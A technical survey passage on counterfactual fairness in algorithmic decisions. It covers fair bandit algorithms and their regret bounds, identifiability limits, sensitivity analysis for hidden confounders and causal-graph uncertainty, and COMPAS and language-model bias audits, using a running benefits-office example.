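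Chen and colleagues' 2025 algorithm does not need a known safe action. It puts a price φ on unfairness and takes the action with the highest value of

estimated reward − φ × (size of estimated disparity − τ).

The penalty weight rises after an action whose estimated disparity exceeds the tolerance τ and falls after one within it. Suppose the office estimates a reward of 0.60 and a disparity of 0.14 for a home visit, and 0.50 and 0.03 for a letter. With τ = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0, it chooses the visit. At a weight of 2, the visit scores 0.52 and the letter 0.64, so it sends the letter.

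The algorithm allows unfair decisions but limits their total unfairness. Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, observe that the 2025 analysis lets fair decisions offset unfair ones. If Ana's disparity is 0.19 and the next applicant's is 0.01, the total excess over τ = 0.1 is zero. Huh and colleagues count each excess separately, which gives 0.09. A stricter version of the 2025 algorithm aims for a total of zero by using a tolerance below τ, but because of the offsetting, even reaching zero would not mean that the office treated everyone fairly.

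The 2025 measure also changes A but leaves the person's other features at their recorded values. At the benefits office, it would keep Ana's score at 55 and so compare her with people like Ben. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the 2017 definition.

Simulations tested the algorithm on cases with 20 possible actions, at least 12 of them fair, and τ = 0.2. A method without a fairness constraint had lower regret but often broke the fairness limit. When rewards from unfair actions counted as zero, the new algorithm did much better. The stricter version had slightly more violations than the standard one, although it is meant to have fewer.

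### When the data cannot reveal the disparity

Huh and colleagues prove that some problems of this kind are impossible. They describe two environments, with two actions and τ = 1/8.

| | Actual reward in both environments | Counterfactual reward in environment 0 | Counterfactual reward in environment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In environment 0 both actions are fair, so action 1 is the best choice. In environment 1 the disparity of action 1 is 5/8, so only action 2 is fair. The actual rewards are identical in both environments, and the decision-maker cannot determine which environment is real, however much data it collects. An office could be in this position if all its applicants belonged to one group.

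Suppose a method takes action 1 in m of T cases and action 2 in the rest. In environment 0, it loses 1/4 of a unit of reward each time it takes action 2, so its regret is (T − m)/4. In environment 1, it exceeds the tolerance by 1/2 each time it takes action 1, for a total of m/2. The larger of these totals is smallest at m = T/3, where both equal T/6. Over 6,000 cases, any method must therefore either lose at least 1,000 units of reward in environment 0 or exceed the tolerance by a total of at least 1,000 in environment 1.

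This example meets all the assumptions of Chen and colleagues' 2025 theorem that regret and violations both grow roughly as √T, so the theorem cannot be true in general. In their proof, they assume that errors in counterfactual predictions shrink as fast as errors in predictions for real cases, just because both kinds of case are described by the same features.

In 2026 the same team added a coverage condition, which rules out such examples by requiring the data to contain information about every weight in the formula. *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Chen, Tian and Quinn, sets separate limits on A's direct and indirect effects and on spurious associations. According to Huh and colleagues, the method forces some exploration and requires each action, taken alone, to provide information about every weight.

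That condition is demanding because, if a weight applies only to home visits, the office can never learn it by sending letters. Huh and colleagues require only that all the actions together cover every weight. The office can then learn the effect of group membership from letters and apply it to visits, but only if group membership has the same weight for both actions. If it matters more for visits, the formula needs an extra weight, which the office can learn only by visiting people in both groups.

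Huh and colleagues also assume that the office already knows each person's counterfactual features, such as the score of 65 that Ana would have had outside her group. Their method learns how features affect rewards but takes the effect of A on those features as given.

### Why the loss grows as T^(2/3)

Finding the disparity may take substantial resources even when the data can reveal it. Huh and colleagues show this with three actions and two new environments.

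| Action | Reward | What the results reveal | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-reward | highest | nothing about the environment | fair only in environment 0 |
| Safe | slightly lower | nothing about the environment | always fair |
| Informative | much lower | which environment is real | always fair |

The decision-maker wants to take the high-reward action if it is fair and the safe action otherwise. Let α be the penalty per case for choosing the wrong one, counting both lost reward and excess disparity. The smaller α is, the more alike the two environments look, and telling them apart takes about 1/α² uses of the informative action.

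Leaving out constants, the decision-maker either pays about 1/α² for exploration or risks losing αT by guessing wrong. The worst value of α makes the two equal:

1/α² = αT, so α = T^(−1/3) and the loss is T^(2/3).

With 1,000 cases, α is 0.1 and the loss is 100. With a million cases, α is 0.01 and the loss is 10,000.

An ordinary bandit algorithm loses much less because it learns the value of a doubtful action by taking it. Each trial loses only α, so 1/α² trials lose 1/α in total. Setting 1/α equal to αT gives a loss of √T, or 1,000 over a million cases. Here the algorithm doesn't know whether the high-reward action is fair, and taking that action gives it no information about fairness.

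Huh and colleagues prove that no method can beat T^(2/3) in the worst case, and that their algorithms match it apart from logarithmic factors. Their simpler algorithm chooses actions at random for a fixed number of cases and then estimates the weights. In each later case, it keeps every action that could still be fair, given the margin of error, and chooses the one whose reward could be highest. The other algorithm returns to random choices whenever its margins are too wide.

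In simulations with 10,000 cases, both algorithms had smaller total violations than earlier methods. Some earlier methods earned more than the best fair policy by choosing unfair actions. However, the simulated versions used margins more than a thousand times narrower than the proofs require. With the constants from the proofs, the recommended period of random choice would have lasted all 10,000 cases. It would end before the last case only if there were more than 50 million cases. The theory therefore describes how losses grow, but it cannot be used to decide how long an office should explore.

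### Reconciling the two rates

Huang and colleagues' limit grows as √T, while Huh and colleagues' grows as T^(2/3), largely because their assumptions differ. F-UCB's proof assumes that each use of an action improves the estimates of its disparity and its reward equally quickly. The high-reward action in the three-action example violates this assumption.

F-UCB's limit also treats the safe policy's slack as fixed. In the worst case that Huh and colleagues construct, τ shrinks as T grows, and the safe action's slack shrinks with it. Putting that slack into F-UCB's formula gives a limit that grows as T^(5/6), which is weaker than T^(2/3).

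Slack also matters in other constrained bandit problems. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which regret and violations grow as T^(3/4) in general, but as √T when some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. An office could hope for √T growth if it had an action well within the tolerance and if ordinary use of each action revealed its disparity. Otherwise, it should expect to take longer to learn, with more regret and more violations.

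### Who bears the cost of learning

F-UCB keeps only actions already shown to be fair, while Huh and colleagues' algorithms keep every action not yet shown to be unfair. In the earlier example, the disparity of a home visit could be anywhere from 0 to 0.17. F-UCB excludes the visit, so Ana gets a phone call. Huh and colleagues' algorithms keep the visit because its disparity may be below 0.1, and choose it because its reward could be as high as 0.65.

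If the true disparity is 0.07, F-UCB denies applicants, including members of the disadvantaged group, a better service. Visits may also stay excluded, because the office makes none and has to learn about them indirectly, from the results of other actions. If the true disparity is 0.17, the permissive rule exceeds the tolerance by 0.07 for every applicant like Ana. These applicants bear the consequences of the office's uncertainty and may never find out.

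Random exploration also burdens the people who apply first. They may get an action that the office already suspects is unfair or ineffective, while later applicants gain from what the office learns. This may be acceptable when the choice is between a letter and a phone call, but it is much harder to justify when the actions include refusing a benefit. In that case, the office has good reason to use the stricter rule.

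### Testing before adopting a policy

An office can avoid some of this burden by running trials first. In *Identifying Best Fair Intervention*, Gao and Feng (2021) give the decision-maker a fixed number of trials, after which it must choose one action to adopt. Their example is an online marketplace choosing between algorithms that predict clicks on advertisements. The trials can include paid volunteers from each group. Gao and Feng measure the probability of choosing the wrong action at the end and ignore rewards lost during the trials.

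The method works in phases, with a margin of 3/2^l in phase l. In phase 5, the margin is about 0.09, so with τ = 0.2 the method classifies an action as fair if its estimated disparity is below about 0.11 and rejects it if the estimate is above about 0.29. Actions in between stay in the trial. The method also rejects actions with clearly lower rewards, but only by comparison with an action already shown to be fair, so a high-reward action that later turns out to be unfair cannot eliminate the best fair one.

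Gao and Feng use the results of one action to estimate those of another, giving more weight to results that the other action would have produced more often. They prove that the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of trials, apart from logarithmic factors. If no action is fair, the method reports this with a probability that approaches 1. But the method compares average outcomes for whole groups, so individual gains and losses can cancel out.

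An experiment compared two versions of the method with an approach that uses half the budget to find fair actions and the other half to find the best of them. Only nine of the 30 candidate actions were fair at a tolerance of 0.03, and every method often chose wrongly. The version that reused data from earlier phases did best, and its error fell as the budget grew.

Both versions also beat the two-stage approach on a simulation built from HEPAR-II, a 70-variable model of liver disease, with ten candidate actions and budgets of 2,000 to 10,000 trials. The method needed to observe only six variables. Gao and Feng used the presence of liver cancer as a stand-in for revenue from a customer, so the simulation tested the method's statistical performance on a complex causal graph, not a medical policy.

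## Measuring how much a fairness verdict depends on the causal model

Most of the verdicts on the benefits office rest on the assumption that belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers an applicant's score by ten points. The original rule, which approves claims scoring 60 or more, is unfair to Ana if the true effect is at least five points, but not if it is smaller.

| Effect of A on the score | Ana's score outside the group | Decision there | Original rule (refuses Ana) | Corrected rule (approves Ana) |
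|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | refuse | fair | unfair |
| 4 | 59 | refuse | fair | unfair |
| 5 | 60 | approve | unfair | fair |
| 10 | 65 | approve | unfair | fair |

The corrected rule adds ten points to the scores of group members. Both rules make the same decision about anyone outside the group, so whatever the size of the effect, exactly one of them gives Ana the same decision in both worlds. An office that wrongly estimates the effect at ten points would replace a rule that is fair to her with one that is not.

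An error in the estimated effect changes the verdict only if it moves the estimate across the breaking point. An estimate of 10, give or take 3, is enough to decide Ana's case, but an estimate of 6 with the same margin is not, because that range includes her breaking point. The breaking point also differs between applicants. It is an effect of 1 for a group member who scored 59 and an effect of 10 for one who scored 50.

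### Three sources of error

Suppose the office knows only that group members score ten points lower on average. It could have the wrong graph of how the variables affect each other. It could have missed a hidden common cause, an unrecorded factor that influences two variables in the graph. Or it could have the right graph but the wrong equations.

| Source of error | What might be true | Ana's score outside the group |
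|---|---|---|
| None | membership lowers every member's score by 10 | 65 |
| Graph | region of birth, which the office records, causes the whole gap | 55 |
| Hidden common cause | an unrecorded factor causes 6 points of the gap and membership 4 | 59 |
| Equations | membership lowers half the members' scores by 20 and leaves the rest alone | 75 or 55 |

### The same data, different counterfactuals

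Better data can correct some of these errors, but even a perfect experiment may not determine the model's equations. Suppose researchers could assign group membership at random, as in a drug trial, and found that the office approves 50 percent of people in Ana's group and 70 percent outside it. Suppose also that each person has a latent factor U from 1 to 10, with every value equally common. Two models match these results. In both, the office approves people inside the group if U is at most 5. Outside the group, it approves people if U is at most 7 in Model 1, and if U is at least 4 in Model 2.

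| Out of every ten people | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in either group | 5 | 2 |
| Approved only outside the group | 2 | 5 |
| Approved only inside the group | 0 | 3 |
| Refused in either group | 3 | 0 |

Both models predict the same approval rates, so those rates can't distinguish them, however many people take part. But the models differ on what would have happened to the same people outside the group. The office refuses five in ten people in the group. Had those five been outside it, the office would have approved two of them under Model 1 and all five under Model 2. Model 2 also implies that three of the five approved people would have been refused outside the group. Group membership therefore decides the result for two people in ten under Model 1 and eight in ten under Model 2.

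The trial cannot distinguish between the models because each person is in only one group. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) makes this point about medical trials, where two arms show the distribution of results under each treatment but not how a patient's result under one treatment relates to the same patient's result under the other. A quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data and the stated causal assumptions. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) formally sets out a method for proving that a quantity is not identifiable, which is to find two models that produce the same data but give different values for the quantity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a general theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the counterfactual distribution.

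*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example with a drug whose average benefit is known at every dose. Alice took a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. In one model, people who do worse than average at a dose of 4 also do worse than average at 6, so Alice would have scored 6.9 at the higher dose. In another, those people do better than average at 6, so she would have scored 12.6. Both models fit the results of a randomised trial of any size.

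An extra assumption can settle such questions. If no one would lose an approval by leaving the group, Model 2 is impossible, and exactly 40 percent of the refused group members would have been approved outside it. Equations that add an error term implicitly make an assumption of this kind, because they keep everyone's rank the same in both worlds. De Lara regards the choice of assumption as arbitrary and proposes a way of writing causal models that states it separately from the parts an experiment can test.

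*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), by the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, acknowledges that counterfactuals require untestable assumptions, but argues that nobody can make substantial claims about fairness to an individual without them.

### Bounds when the equations are unknown

An office that cannot defend any particular equation may still be able to put bounds on the disparity. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume that the graph is right and that there are no hidden common causes. They prove that the chance that a person would receive a given decision in the other group is identifiable unless the description of the person includes a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the decision.

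At the benefits office, the score is such a feature. The data can show how often members of Ana's group would be approved if they were not in it, but not how often this would be true of the members who, like Ana, scored 55.

For these cases, Wu, Zhang and Wu calculate bounds by trying every value the affected features could have had in the other group and taking the highest and lowest results. Suppose caseworkers approve 60 percent of applicants with an unbroken work record and 30 percent of those with a broken one, regardless of group. Ana's record is broken but might have been unbroken if she were not in the group. Her chance of approval would then have been between 30 and 60 percent, so the disparity is between 0 and 0.3. If the two approval rates were 48 and 45 percent, the disparity could not exceed 0.03, and the office would meet a tolerance of 0.05 whatever Ana's record would have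 been.

The bounds are useless for the office's original rule. Some scores guarantee approval and others guarantee refusal, so Ana's chance of approval if she were outside the group could be anything from 0 to 1. In general, the bounds are informative only when the decision does not depend heavily on the features that A affects.

Wu, Zhang and Wu checked their bounds on 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew the true equations. They divided people into four profiles. The disparity is the chance of a favourable decision in the other group minus the actual chance. They set τ to 0.05.

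| Profile | Lower bound | Upper bound | True disparity | Verdict from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 | unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 | unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 | undetermined |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 | unfair |

All four true values lie within the bounds, and three of the verdicts are certain even though the bounds are wide. The decisions about profile 3 were within the tolerance, but an auditor without the true equations could not have known that.

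The same simulation shows that assuming the wrong equations can make a predictor counterfactually unfair. Wu, Zhang and Wu built a predictor from residuals, the Level 3 method, which assumes additive errors, although the true equations did not have them. For one profile, changing the group changed the predictor's chance of a favourable decision from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues use these bounds in their bandit method when A affects a person's other features. *PC-Fairness* (2019) derives its own bounds for a broader class of measures that includes effects along chosen paths.

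### Hidden common causes

Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds do not cover factors missing from the graph. Suppose some applicants grew up in a region with few jobs, which lowers their scores by 20 points, and the office has no record of this. If the share of applicants from that region is 30 percentage points higher in Ana's group than outside it, the region accounts for 20 × 0.3 = 6 points of the ten-point gap. Group membership then accounts for only 4 points, so the original rule is fair to Ana.

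The office can calculate how much hidden factors would have to explain to change the verdict. The verdict on Ana changes if they explain more than 5 points of the gap, which here requires a difference of more than 25 percentage points. Someone who knows the region can judge whether a difference that large is plausible. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) compares the strength a hidden factor would need with the strength of factors already on record. If age explains 2 points of the gap, for instance, a hidden factor would have to be more than two and a half times as strong as age to change the verdict.

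This approach, called sensitivity analysis, goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply it to fair predictors in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. In their law school model, race affects college grades and LSAT scores, and grades also affect LSAT scores. Grades and LSAT scores each have their own error term. A hidden factor that influences both, such as illness, would make the two errors correlated. The auditor cannot determine this correlation from the data, so they set a maximum, p_max, and find the worst unfairness that a correlation within that limit could produce.

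1. Fit the equations as if the errors were independent, and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Choose a correlation between the errors and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to calculate each student's counterfactual grades and test scores.
4. Calculate residuals from these counterfactual records with the original equations, and run the predictor on them.
5. Average the squared difference between each student's two predictions.

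The worst case is at p_max when there are two error terms, but it may not be when there are more, so Kilbertus and colleagues search over combinations of correlations. They applied this search to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. They predicted health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, and treated race as the protected attribute.

In both datasets, unfairness rose at small correlations, levelled off, and rose again near the maximum correlation. For the law school data, Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slightly wrong equations caused the early rise and numerical instability caused the later one. Unfairness always stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one using every feature and one leaving out race. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the figures for the ordinary predictors measure the distance between their predictions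 and the fair predictor's, not the change in a student's prediction when race changes.

A linear example suggests why the damage was limited. Suppose membership of a group lowers grades by 10, each grade point adds 0.5 to the test score, and the errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.4. A regression that ignores the correlation estimates that each grade point adds 0.9 and that membership directly adds 4. If a member were outside the group, their grades would be 10 higher and their test score 5 higher. Both regression estimates are wrong, but together they give the same rise in the test score, since 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The student's residuals are therefore the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and so is any prediction based on them.

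A hidden link between two features therefore doesn't necessarily make such a predictor unfair, as long as the hidden factor is unrelated to A. But it misleads anyone who judges paths separately, because the regression shows a direct advantage of 4 points that doesn't exist.

Because the unrecorded region at the benefits office is related to A, it is more harmful. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for such factors. The paper bounds A's direct and indirect effects and the remaining spurious association, rather than the disparity for one person. The parameter Γ limits the strength of hidden factors, and Γ = 1 means there are none. If half of all people belong to the group, Γ = 2 allows a hidden factor to be up to a third more or less common among members than it would be if membership were assigned at random.

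In simulations, the bounds contained the true effects once Γ was large enough. In one simulation, an ordinary model had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14, and a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden factors still had a direct effect between 0.05 and 0.06.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) avoids choosing a strength for the hidden causes. It samples many models that reproduce the data, hidden causes included, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. The method works for categorical data, where a hidden cause needs only a limited number of possible values (17 are enough for four connected yes-or-no variables). The remaining 5 percent of models may fit the data equally well, so an auditor who wants the worst case should use the full range of results.

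They applied the method to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For two groups of women, the method showed whether being male would have raised or lowered the chance of a high score, but it gave only a wide range for the size of the change. For a woman with at most two prior offences and a minor charge, being male would have raised the chance by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman with more than two prior offences and a serious charge, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 points.

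Fairness measures that don't use counterfactuals also need sensitivity analysis. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) tested common group measures on 14 datasets in *The Fragility of Fairness* and found that even small biases in the data could undermine the results.

### Uncertainty about the graph

Kilbertus and colleagues take the graph as given. Drawing it by hand is difficult, since ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops. Algorithms can search for graphs that fit the data, but often cannot determine which way an arrow points. If two variables are correlated and nothing else is known, an arrow in either direction fits equally well.

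Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, audit a classifier under many graphs instead of one.

1. An expert lists restrictions, such as "nothing in the record causes race".
2. The auditor resamples the data, typically 100 times, and runs a search algorithm on each sample.
3. Where the algorithm leaves an arrow's direction open, the auditor keeps every graph consistent with its result.
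4. For each graph, the auditor fits linear equations and calculates everyone's counterfactual record.
5. The classifier processes these records, and the auditor reports how many decisions switch, with the average and the spread across graphs.

They also measure how much the graphs differ. The measure is 0 if each arrow appears in either all of the graphs or none of them, and 1 if each arrow appears in half of them.

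The first test used 1,000 simulated people, each with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used only the features. For logistic regression, the table shows the share of people with an unfavourable result who would have had a favourable one if they had belonged to the other group.

| Expert's restriction | Average share | 95% range | Disagreement, all arrows | Disagreement, A and its descendants |
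|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Without restrictions, the audit is inconclusive. Once the expert says that A comes first, at least half of the unfavourable decisions switch under nearly every graph. In the third row, the expert forbids an arrow that the other results indicate is real, so each counterfactual keeps the person's actual X₁. Almost no decisions switch, and the audit clears an unfair classifier with high confidence. The other two types of classifier gave similar results.

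The spread therefore measures agreement only among the graphs that the expert allowed. Valério and colleagues suggest that rising disagreement is a sign that the data do not support a restriction. Here, compared with the second row, disagreement rose across all arrows but fell among A and its descendants, the part of the graph that matters most for fairness.

Disagreement can also rise after a sensible restriction. The Adult dataset contains 48,842 census records, and the classifiers predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Without restrictions, the researchers found no discrimination by gender, but with high uncertainty. After they ruled out arrows from job and family variables to sex, age, race and native country, they found, with high confidence, discrimination against women, but disagreement rose from 0.50 to 0.67. This audit used only 10 resamples, and its reported graph counts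 must be wrong, because 10 searches cannot produce the 29 distinct results listed.

### Opposite verdicts on the same court records

For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues trained new classifiers on the court records of 6,150 Black and white defendants, leaving out race. They assumed that race, age and sex do not cause one another and that nothing else in the record causes them. The percentages below are averages across graphs.

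| Classifier | Of white defendants predicted not to reoffend, share whose prediction would switch if they were Black | Of Black defendants predicted to reoffend, share whose prediction would switch if they were white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

The ranges were narrow, at most five percentage points wide. But Rho and colleagues, using data from the same source, found that race had no counterfactual effect on the COMPAS score. The two teams audited different algorithms, so their results need not match, but the results differ mainly because the teams assumed different causal graphs.

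Valério and colleagues' search algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so if race comes first, its correlation with criminal record has to appear in the graph as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues' algorithm allows hidden common causes, and their final graph has no path of arrows from race to the score. That graph implies that race has no effect on the score, so the whole gap of 25 percentage points in the rate of high scores is classed as a spurious association.

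Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious association should count as unfair too, and they do not conclude that COMPAS is fair. They suggest that the hidden cause might be where a defendant lives. But if race affects where people live, the graph needs an arrow from race to neighbourhood, and the effect is no longer zero.

Neither audit covers every source of error. Valério and colleagues vary the graph but assume linear equations and no hidden causes. Rho and colleagues' method allows hidden causes, flexible equations and several graphs, but their COMPAS analysis used only one graph for each attribute. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes two newer approaches that avoid structural equations by measuring the effects of interventions instead of individual counterfactuals. Singh and colleagues weight each graph by how well it fits the data, and Chikahara groups variables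 into clusters so that fewer arrows are uncertain.

### Audits that change only the stated group

A simpler audit changes the group or name in a record, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. This treats A as if it affected no other input. The audit would find no changed decisions in Valério and colleagues' COMPAS classifiers, because they do not take race as an input. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) instead carries the change through the structural equations, so the other features change too.

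This audit wrongly clears the benefits office's original rule when the effect is ten points. It also wrongly fails the corrected rule, because it removes Ana from the group without raising her score, so she loses her ten-point correction and stays at 55.

Audits of language models often vary a person's demographic details and keep the other facts the same. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 this way on 70 kinds of decision. The prompts either stated the person's age, race and gender or used a name that suggested race and gender. In some settings the model favoured women and non-white people. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested newer models on hiring. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed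 by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates.

These results show how the model responds to the name or label, not that the favoured group does better overall. Suppose a model approves Ana's application 33 percent of the time under her own name and 30 percent under a name from the other group. The audit finds a 3-point advantage for her group. But suppose also that she would have had an unbroken work record outside the group, and that the model approves such applications 50 percent of the time. Her group membership then lowers her chance of approval by 17 points.

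An audit that changes only names needs no structural equations, so none of the errors described above can affect its answer to the narrower question. Those errors can affect an audit that also changes the rest of the application. Karvonen and Marks also found that models can infer a candidate's group from the college on a résumé. To change the college as well, an auditor would have to decide which one the candidate would have attended had they belonged to a different group.

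## Deciding when several causal models remain plausible

An audit can reach different verdicts under different causal models, and the benefits office still has to decide about Ana. Suppose its experts disagree only about the size of the group effect. Some think being in the disadvantaged group lowers a score by 4 points, and others think 10. Ana scored 55, so outside the group she would have scored 59 under the first model and 65 under the second.

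### Exact fairness under both models

Let π(x, a) be the probability that the office approves someone with score x in group a. A policy that is exactly fair under both models satisfies, for every score x,

π(x, 1) = π(x + 4, 0) and π(x, 1) = π(x + 10, 0).

Therefore π(x + 4, 0) = π(x + 10, 0), so any two people outside the group whose scores differ by six points must have the same chance of approval. The same is true inside the group, because π(x + 6, 1) = π(x + 10, 0) = π(x, 1).

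The chance of approval therefore repeats every six points. The policy could approve scores of 60, 61 and 62, refuse 63, 64 and 65, and start approving again at 66, but no office could defend that. A sensible policy never gives a higher score a lower chance of approval. Since the chance at 66 must equal the chance at 60, it cannot rise in between, so it is the same at every score and in both groups.

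The earlier forced lotteries arose because a single model left people's counterfactual scores uncertain. Here each model determines Ana's counterfactual score exactly, and the lottery comes from having to satisfy both models at once. A third model with an effect of 5 would rule out even the striped policy, because whole-number scores one point apart would need the same chance. Russell and colleagues point out that, in general, each additional model adds constraints, until only a constant predictor satisfies them all.

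### What a tolerance allows

Suppose the office instead corrects scores by 7 points, midway between the two estimates, and lets the chance of approval rise gradually:

chance of approval = 0.5 + 0.02 × (X + 7A − 60), but never below 0 or above 1.

Ana's corrected score is 62, which gives her a 54 percent chance. Outside the group, her chance would have been 48 percent if the effect is 4 and 60 percent if it is 10. Under either model, changing anyone's group moves their corrected score by exactly three points, so the disparity is at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06.

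The gradual rise is essential. If the office instead approved everyone with a corrected score of at least 60, it would approve Ana. But under the 4-point model, it would have refused her had she been outside the group, so her disparity would be 1.

The rule also separates strong claims from weak ones poorly. The chance of approval rises from 0 to 1 over 50 points, so outside the group an applicant with a strong claim (U = 25) has an 80 percent chance and one with a weak claim (U = 5) has a 40 percent chance. A steeper rule would separate them better but would need a larger tolerance.

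### Training under several models

Russell and colleagues build this kind of compromise into the training of a predictor. Their candidate models can differ in their arrows or latent factors, and can also reflect a moral disagreement. In a model of university graduation, for example, a strict meritocrat might keep a student's study hours at their actual value when race changes, while someone else would let the hours change too.

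For each causal model, the method compares the prediction for a person's actual record with the prediction for the record they would have had in the other group. If the model determines this counterfactual record exactly, the two predictions may differ by at most τ. If the model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual record, they may differ by more than τ with probability at most δ.

In the variant where Ana lost ten points with probability two thirds and none otherwise, the gradual rule gives her a 54 percent chance of approval. Outside the group, her chance would have been 60 percent if she lost the points and 40 percent if she did not. Only the second case, with a difference of 14 percentage points, exceeds τ = 0.1. That case has probability one third, so the rule passes for Ana only if δ is at least one third.

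Training minimises

average prediction error + λ × Σⱼ average of max(0, Δⱼ − τ)

where Δⱼ is the size of the difference under model j. A difference within the tolerance adds nothing, and a larger one adds only the excess. With τ = 0.05, Ana's disparity of 0.06 would add 0.01 for each of the two models. If a model gives only probabilities, the method averages the excess over sampled values of U.

The builder trains with many values of λ and keeps the smallest one that meets the limit, because a larger λ reduces accuracy and can make the calculation unstable. This search enforces a maximum disparity, which a fixed λ does not. The user still has to choose τ and δ. Russell and colleagues plot accuracy for many combinations, which shows how much accuracy is lost at each level of fairness. Once trained, the predictor is easier to use than FairLearning because it does not need to infer anyone's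 latent factors.

They first tested the method on Black and white students in the law school data, with the Level 2 and Level 3 models from 2017 as the two candidates. The error rose as τ fell. They then predicted reoffending from the COMPAS court records, using two causal models with different arrows. Even with a small δ, logistic regression and a neural network did much better than a constant prediction and approached the accuracy of unconstrained predictors as τ rose. With δ = 0.5 and τ of at least 0.13, logistic regression did as well as the neural network.

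Those last settings give a very weak guarantee, because a difference above 0.13 can still have a probability of one half. The researchers also required the limit to hold for only 95 percent of people. They checked fairness only under the models used in training, so the experiments do not show what happens if a third model is true.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the paper does not explain where the list of candidate models should come from. People who do not know the true model often have only data.

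### When only part of the graph is known

The graph-search algorithms described earlier can supply part of such a list. They leave some arrow directions open, and each way of filling these in gives a candidate graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort the features by whether they descend from A in these candidates. A feature is a definite descendant of A if it descends from A in every candidate graph, a possible descendant if it does so in only some, and a definite non-descendant if it does so in none.

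The cautious method, Fair, uses only definite non-descendants of A as inputs, so it may discard useful information that A does not affect. FairRelax adds the possible descendants, so it may include features that A does affect.

Suppose the data link group membership to work record and work record to the score, and membership does not help predict the score once the record is known. The arrows could run from membership through the record to the score, run in the opposite direction, or run from the record to both of the others. The record and the score are therefore possible descendants of membership. If the office also assumes that nothing in the data causes membership, only the first model remains, and both become definite descendants.

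Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing causes A, every feature is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A, so the builder can choose inputs as if the whole graph were known. This assumption is reasonable for sex but can fail for other attributes. If the region where people grew up influences group membership, the assumption reverses that arrow, and the office discards region unnecessarily.

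They tested the methods on 100 random graphs with ten variables and 20 arrows each. In one version of the test they derived the partly known graph from the true one, and in the other they used an algorithm to learn it from the data.

| Inputs | Unfairness, correct partial graph | Error | Unfairness, learned graph | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and A | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
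| All features except A | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Fair | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |

With a correct partial graph, Fair was perfectly fair, but its error was over 80 percent higher than that of the predictor that used every input. With a learned graph, Fair was almost as unfair as FairRelax. A variable labeled a "definite" non-descendant is certain to be one only if the rest of the learned graph is correct. In a related experiment, FairRelax's unfairness fell from 0.075 when experts supplied 10 percent of the missing edge directions to 0.018 when they supplied 60 percent.

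These methods stay at Level 1, so they can leave a model with no usable inputs. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, found this problem in data on 32,581 borrowers, where every feature was a descendant of age. Their newer method uses all the features and penalises unfairness during training. In simulations, with some settings, it was about as fair as a model using only definite non-descendants and about as accurate as one using every feature.

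However, the newer method replaces individual counterfactuals with a group measure, interventional fairness, which requires predictions to have the same distribution whether everyone is in one group or everyone is in the other. The user can hold some features fixed, such as strength for a construction job. Zuo and colleagues say the method does not extend to counterfactual fairness, because computing counterfactuals on a partly known graph is still unsolved.

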